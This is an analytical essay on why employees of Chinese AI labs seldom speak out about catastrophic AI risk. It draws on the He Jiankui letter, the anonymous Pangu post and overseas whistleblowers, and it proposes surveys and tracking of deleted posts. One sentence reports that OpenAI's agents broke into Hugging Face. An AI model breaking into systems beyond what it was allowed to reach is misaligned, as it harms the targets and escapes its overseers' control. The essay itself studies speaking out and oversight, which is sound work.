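| Observation | Fear of punishment | Careers and missing support | No expectation of catastrophe | The state decides | Approved channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey | Many are worried, but few admit it when asked directly | Many are worried and admit it in private | Few are worried | Some are worried, but most leave the matter to the government | Many are worried and have told a manager or professor |
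| Record of deleted posts | Posts against Chinese labs disappear, especially joint ones | Few deletions | Few posts by staff to delete | Few posts against Chinese labs | Few posts by staff to delete |
| Interviews with leavers | They hid worries from officials and managers | They hid worries to protect money and jobs | They gave catastrophe little thought | They thought the decision was not theirs | They describe objections they raised internally |
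| Serious accident at a Chinese lab | Anonymous leaks, which soon disappear | Objections from people who can afford to leave | Alarm appears for the first time | Staff look to Beijing to act | Internal rules change without public protest |
| Chinese models match American ones | Silence continues | Silence continues | Worry rises, then some dissent | Silence continues | More objections inside the labs |
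| A protected reporting channel opens | Few reports to officials, more to a trusted outsider | Many reports | Few reports | More reports to officials | Few new reports, because staff already had a route |

Real results would probably be messier than this, but a few existing cases already bear on these predictions.

### The letter against He Jiankui

In 2018 Chinese scientists wrote the kind of joint safety statement that is missing from the AI labs. On 26 November, news spread that He Jiankui, a biologist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, claimed to have created the first gene-edited babies, twin girls edited to resist HIV. That same day 122 scientists condemned him in a letter on the Chinese social network Weibo. The state newspaper China Daily had reported the letter by 18:29 (Wang and Wang 2018).

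In the letter, as translated in Quartz's *More than 100 Chinese scientists have condemned the CRISPR baby experiment*, the scientists call the experiment "crazy" and its ethical review insufficient. They warn that irreversible changes will enter the human gene pool, and say the episode is unfair to the many Chinese scientists who follow the rules. They ask regulators and research institutes to make laws, investigate fully and publish what they find. They write that Pandora's box is open and that people need to close it "before we lose our last chance". Much of this could go into a letter about superintelligence with few changes.

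Going by the employers listed in Quartz, 108 of the signatories worked in mainland China, including one at the Army Medical University, one worked in Hong Kong and 13 worked abroad. All the signatories worked at universities, hospitals or research institutes, and none at He's own university. So nobody on the list was publicly opposing their own employer, which a dissenter at DeepSeek would have to do.

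Officials had also acted before the letter, which the South China Morning Post's *Chinese scientists condemn ‘crazy’ and ‘unethical’ gene-editing experiment* attributes to the neuroscientist Qiu Zilong. According to the article, Shenzhen's health commission had already said that day that nobody had registered the experiment with the city's medical ethics body. The ethics body opened an investigation. On Tuesday officials joined scientists in denouncing He's claims, Shepherd and Ruwitch (2018) reported for Reuters in *Scientists, officials in China abhor gene editing that geneticist claims*. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced him to three years in prison.

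The letter slightly weakens two of the explanations. More than a hundred Chinese professionals organised a signed public statement about safety within hours, apparently without help from a nonprofit, so a lack of support can't fully explain why AI staff haven't done the same. The letter also shows that collective expression on Weibo isn't always too dangerous to attempt, although censors generally treat it more harshly than individual criticism.

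But the signatories had an easy target. He was one man, no national plan depended on his experiment, and condemning him protected the reputation of Chinese science. A letter asking Chinese labs to slow down would go against both the AI+ targets and the state-run Global Times. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a letter condemning a small company for releasing a dangerous model after regulators had started to investigate it. If lab staff signed that letter, it would show that they can speak out together, but not that they can criticize their own managers.

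A better opportunity may have arisen on 30 September 2026, when Zeng Yi, who had warned the UN Security Council about extinction, wrote in *Study Times*, a Central Party School newspaper, that nobody should develop or deploy superintelligence until its controllability is guaranteed. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Zeng warned of a "Chernobyl moment" and wanted people kept involved whenever AI improves itself. An engineer could quote the article for some protection, as with Xi's remarks about human control. It wouldn't remove every risk. Colville also notes that Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu, has named superintelligence and recursive self-improvement as the company's goals, so staff there would contradict him by agreeing with Zeng. If staff at labs without such a stated goal also ignore the article, fear of the state becomes a somewhat worse explanation and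 disbelief becomes a better one.

### The anonymous post about Huawei's Pangu

The closest Chinese case to an anonymous whistleblower at an AI developer involved an allegation of copying. Huawei had just published the code of Pangu Pro MoE, a language model trained on its own Ascend chips. On 4 July 2025, an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub, an American code-sharing site, alleging an "extraordinary correlation" between that model and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. The Decoder reports that the similarity was especially strong in the distribution of the two models' attention parameters.

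Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation the next day. It said it had developed the model independently, not by further training another company's model, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). It acknowledged using open-source code, which it called common practice, and said it had followed the licences. HonestAGI's paper soon disappeared from GitHub, although a copy survived on the Wayback Machine.

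A different anonymous author posted "Pangu's Sorrow" on GitHub that Sunday, 6 July. A forum copy made the same afternoon preserves the Chinese text. The author claimed to work on the Pangu team and offered details as proof, including the crayfish at one Saturday tea during a work camp in Suzhou. The author mainly alleged that a rival group inside the lab had repeatedly retrained other companies' models and presented them as Huawei's own. One supposedly upgraded model had 82 layers where its predecessor had 107, and its code still used Qwen's class names. A Huawei representative would not comment beyond the lab's statement, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Laboratório de IA da Huawei nega acusações de que copiou rivais*. Nobody has publicly confirmed the author's identity or the allegations.

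If the author was genuine, the post is unusually good evidence about what stops Chinese staff from speaking out. The author had a family to support, feared losing the job, and was afraid to use internal records because Huawei's information security staff might trace them. Colleagues had wanted to report the matter through an internal conduct channel, but the author had heard that managers stopped them. One departing colleague declined to write a public farewell about it, partly because it would waste time and partly for fear of making life worse for those who stayed. Fear of harming colleagues plays little part in any of the five explanations, though it could silence someone who has nothing left to lose personally.

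The author also feared for their family's physical safety, and promised to post every day as proof of being unharmed. A reader on the forum worried that the author might become "a second 251", referring to Li Hongyuan, a former Huawei employee whom police held for 251 days after a dispute with the company over his departure, before prosecutors dropped the case. Fortune (2019) reported that he had spent eight months in prison. At least this reader saw one employee's punishment as a sign of what might happen to another, which fits the fear explanation.

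Still, the author posted it on a foreign site, where Chinese programmers had also organised the 996.ICU campaign against overwork in 2019, and foreign newspapers reported the accusation within days. A similar post about a dangerous model would probably have reached the press too. The lack of such a post is only modest evidence that worry about catastrophe is rare, because an engineer angry about a copied model has specific wrongdoing to describe, while one worried about superintelligence may have only an opinion.

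### People who moved abroad

If a Chinese education made it hard to take catastrophic risk seriously, we would expect few people who had one to sign the American letter of July 2026. Two of its most senior signatories studied at Tsinghua, according to their public biographies. Shengjia Zhao, listed in akrolsmir's copy of the list of signatories as chief scientist of Meta AI, took his first degree there before moving to Stanford. Chinese-born Dawn Song, listed as a vice-president for AI research at Meta, studied there before moving to the United States.

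A fair count would take everyone at one American lab who has a public CV, then compare how many people with a first degree from a mainland Chinese university signed with how many colleagues in similar jobs did. Counting Chinese names on the list wouldn't work, because someone with a Chinese surname may have grown up in Singapore or San Jose. If 4% of both groups had signed, a Chinese education would seem to matter little. If 1% of the mainland graduates and 4% of their colleagues had signed, one possible reason is that the graduates were less worried. But people on temporary visas, or with parents in China, may also prefer not to sign political statements.

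Emigrants are also a self-selected group. Suppose 5% of Chinese AI graduates are inclined to worry about catastrophe, and they are three times as likely as the rest to join an American lab, perhaps because they have read its founders' warnings. About 14% of those who move would then be worried, even if moving changed nobody's mind. Moving probably does change some minds, since new researchers at Anthropic hear the argument from coworkers. Even a high rate of signing among emigrants would therefore be weak evidence about colleagues who stayed in Beijing.

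People who worked at an American lab and then returned to China would be a better test, because each can be compared with their own past. If researchers who used to post about AI risk in San Francisco stop when they join ByteDance but still discuss it privately, fear or career concerns are likely reasons. If they say privately that they have lost interest, a change of belief is more likely.

Chinese firms' overseas offices have the same owners but are outside China, and a few of their American employees have spoken out. Caixin Global's *Ex-Huawei Worker Alleges Whistleblower Retaliation in Lawsuit* (2018) describes a former senior architect at Huawei's California subsidiary. He alleged that Huawei wanted him to get into a Facebook summit under a false company name, and that it fired him after he reported this to human resources. He sued for more than $100 million, and Huawei rejected his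 claims. Whistleblower Network News describes a former head of a unit in TikTok's Trust and Safety division who told congressional investigators and the Washington Post that American users' data was unsafe. He stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, and said TikTok had fired him for raising the problem internally.

Neither case was about the danger of AI. Both men also had a receptive audience, because American politicians were already suspicious of Huawei and TikTok. Still, the cases suggest that a Chinese owner can't prevent whistleblowing where courts, reporters and legislators are willing to help. This fits the fear and career explanations better than the others.

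Noah's Ark has an office in London as well as in Shenzhen and Hong Kong, according to Folha de Pernambuco. British law protects some employees who disclose dangers to health or safety. If punishment in China keeps staff quiet, London researchers without relatives in China should be more willing to object than colleagues in Shenzhen. The searches found no such objection, but they didn't cover overseas offices separately, and an office with a few dozen researchers would probably produce none in most years anyway.

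Former staff who have settled abroad would be easier to reach. ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that Manus was closing its Chinese operations and cutting 80% of its staff there in July 2025. Manus built agents rather than frontier models, so its former employees could say more about the industry's habits than about how DeepSeek or Moonshot trains a model.

### A list experiment

In a list experiment, people report how many statements they agree with, but not which ones. Suppose half of the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements, such as "I use AI to write code every day" and "I would like to start a company". The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, "AI built by companies like mine could cause mass deaths." If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the extra 0.4 must come from the sensitive statement,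 because random assignment makes the groups otherwise alike. This implies that 40% of respondents hold the view, without revealing which respondents do.

The protection fails for anyone who agrees with all five statements, because a count of five reveals the sensitive answer. The harmless statements should therefore include one that nearly everybody accepts and one that nearly everybody rejects.

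The bigger problem is precision. If the numbers people report have a standard deviation of one, 200 people in each group would give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so an estimate of 40% could mean anything from 20% to 60%. A margin of five points would take roughly 3,000 people in each group, or 6,000 in total, which is more than the 5,000 we assumed work on models at all seven Chinese developers. A list experiment could show whether worry is common or rare, but it couldn't distinguish 2% from 6%, a difference that affects how many dissenters we should expect.

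A list experiment is more useful when researchers also ask some staff directly. If the list implies that 40% hold a view but only 10% admit it when asked, about 30% of staff are hiding it. Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg made this comparison with the Chinese public in *Self-censorship of regime support in authoritarian states* (2019), and found that direct questions overstated support for the government by about 25 percentage points. They asked about the regime itself, so lab staff might be much less likely to hide their views on AI.

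A large gap between the two answers would point to fear of the state, although some staff might be hiding their worry from colleagues instead. Staff who are mainly protecting their careers should be more willing to answer a direct question that their employer will never see. To test the other two explanations, researchers could run further surveys with the statements "Deciding what AI is for is the government's job" and "I have told a manager that a model was unsafe". Each extra statement needs more respondents, and the workforce may be too small to supply them.

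### Deleted posts and people who left

Researchers could track deletions without surveying or interviewing anyone. Every hour, they could save public posts about AI risk from WeChat accounts, Weibo and Zhihu and note which had disappeared. They would sort the posts by author, by whether one person or a group wrote them, and by whether they criticised American labs, Chinese labs or the whole industry.

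Chinese media have covered the American resignations. A long essay on Huxiu, published on 6 October 2026 and first posted on WeChat, discusses why top researchers are deserting their own companies. It covers the agreements that stop departing employees from criticising an employer, and compares their position with Robert Oppenheimer's after the atomic bomb. In a September article for Yicai, Liu concluded that the people who know advanced models best are growing more worried. If platforms leave such articles up but remove similar ones about Moonshot, removal depends more on which company an article criticises than on its subject.

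Suppose 2% of 1,000 posts about American labs disappear, but eight of 40 posts about Chinese labs do. At the American rate, we would expect fewer than one of those 40 to disappear, so chance could hardly account for the difference. A more likely problem is that there aren't 40 posts to study. If staff write nothing, we couldn't tell from the record whether fear or indifference stopped them. WeChat usually displays different notices for posts deleted by the author and posts removed by the platform, but a post deleted after a manager's phone call would look like a voluntary deletion.

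Interviews could fill part of this gap. The Huxiu essay draws on a New York Magazine article about eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They left in different years and for different reasons, including fear of losing control and opposition to military work. In the essay's reading, all of them had known about the danger when they joined, some had joined because of it, and all later lost trust in the people in charge.

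An interviewer could ask former staff of Chinese labs the same questions: whether they thought about catastrophe before they joined, when they last disagreed with a decision to release a model, and whom they told. Questions about particular events are better than "Were you afraid to speak?", which invites people to describe themselves as brave victims or loyal colleagues. An answer that someone never thought about catastrophe supports the disbelief explanation, while an account of objecting three times in meetings supports the approved-channels explanation, even if every objection failed.

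The job market offers another test. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* cites a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that engineers are finding it harder to get into Chinese AI labs, which now hire to fill specific gaps instead of building whole teams. Under the career explanation, staff may have kept quiet because they could easily move to a rival or because they feared that complaining would hurt their chances of getting another job. A tighter market should produce more complaints in the first case and fewer in the second. Senior researchers may still be able to move easily, so the change would probably appear first among junior staff.

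### An accident, equal models or a safe channel

An accident at a Chinese lab would be the quickest test of how staff behave when they have something specific to report. The Kimi K3 and DeepSeek incidents make such an accident plausible, but outsiders may never hear of a serious one. Colville notes that rules from 2025 require Chinese companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, and the public first learned from Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had broken into it. Colville argues that developers and victims in China are both less reliable sources of such news.

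Information can move out of public view, as it did at Zhipu. The company had kept a public list of software weaknesses found by its GLM-5.3 model, and said the list included only weaknesses that were already known. It later removed the list from its website and now says there that future findings will appear in state databases. If an accident did become public, the best evidence would come from the following weeks. If leaks appeared and then vanished, that would suggest fear. A sudden interest in catastrophe among people who had never discussed it would suggest that they had not been worried before.

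The first test may come when Chinese models match American ones in capability. In November 2026 Colville reported that a Moonshot model came within a few points of Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark, even though Moonshot had removed dangerous cyber data. One benchmark doesn't show that the models are equal overall. But if Eric Xu of Huawei is right that developers must reach the frontier to feel its risks, alarm should grow at Moonshot during 2027, before it grows at labs with weaker models. If Chinese models match American ones across the dangerous abilities for a year and surveys still find little worry, we should conclude that the capability gap was not the main reason.

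A protected reporting channel would test the career explanation most directly. It would have to accept anonymous reports, forbid retaliation and publish how many reports it received. California could provide a comparison, because SB 53 requires the state's attorney general to publish anonymised summaries of such reports every year from 2027. In China, much would depend on who ran the channel. An engineer who thinks Beijing should decide what AI is for has good reason to use a channel run by the CAC, but one who fears the state would avoid it. We would therefore learn much more from two channels, one official and one at a university, than from either alone. Even then, a lack of reports in the first year might only mean that staff were waiting to see what happened to whoever reported first.

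### The danger to participants

Several of these tests could get people into serious trouble. A list experiment hides each person's answer but not the fact that they took part. DeepSeek is small enough that an age, a job title and a university could identify someone. Foreign organisations need official approval to run social surveys in China. Staff would have little reason to trust an approved survey, and an unapproved one would expose them and the researchers to legal risk.

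Meeting an interviewer also leaves traces. HRIC (2026), a monthly report from the nonprofit Human Rights in China, describes a leaked platform developed for police near Beijing that tracks foreigners in China. The platform included journalists who had been in Beijing around 2021, recorded one of them at the same intersection 78 times, and charted her associates. An engineer who had coffee with a tracked journalist could end up on such a chart. A Chinese company has also tried to build software that uses phone, social media and location data to predict who may become a political risk, according to Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk*. That work appeared to be at the research stage, and American chip controls seem to have slowed it.

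The penalty can be harsh when criticism names an official. In its weekly brief of 3 February 2026, HRIC reported that the journalists Liu Hu and Wu Yingjiao had gone missing, and that Sichuan police had taken Wu from another province. The group suspected this was because of their article about a county Party secretary. An engineer answering a researcher's questions about AI would probably face much less danger, but the researcher can't guarantee that.

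The risk also extends to people who never agreed to take part. If a foreign study reported that 40% of staff at a named lab secretly feared its products, managers might start looking for those employees. Studies should therefore combine results from several labs. Interviewers should begin with people who have left China for good and have no close family there, although this again relies on emigrants, who are unusual. Recording deletions and observing what happens after an accident put nobody new at risk, so these should come first, even though a list experiment would answer the main question faster.
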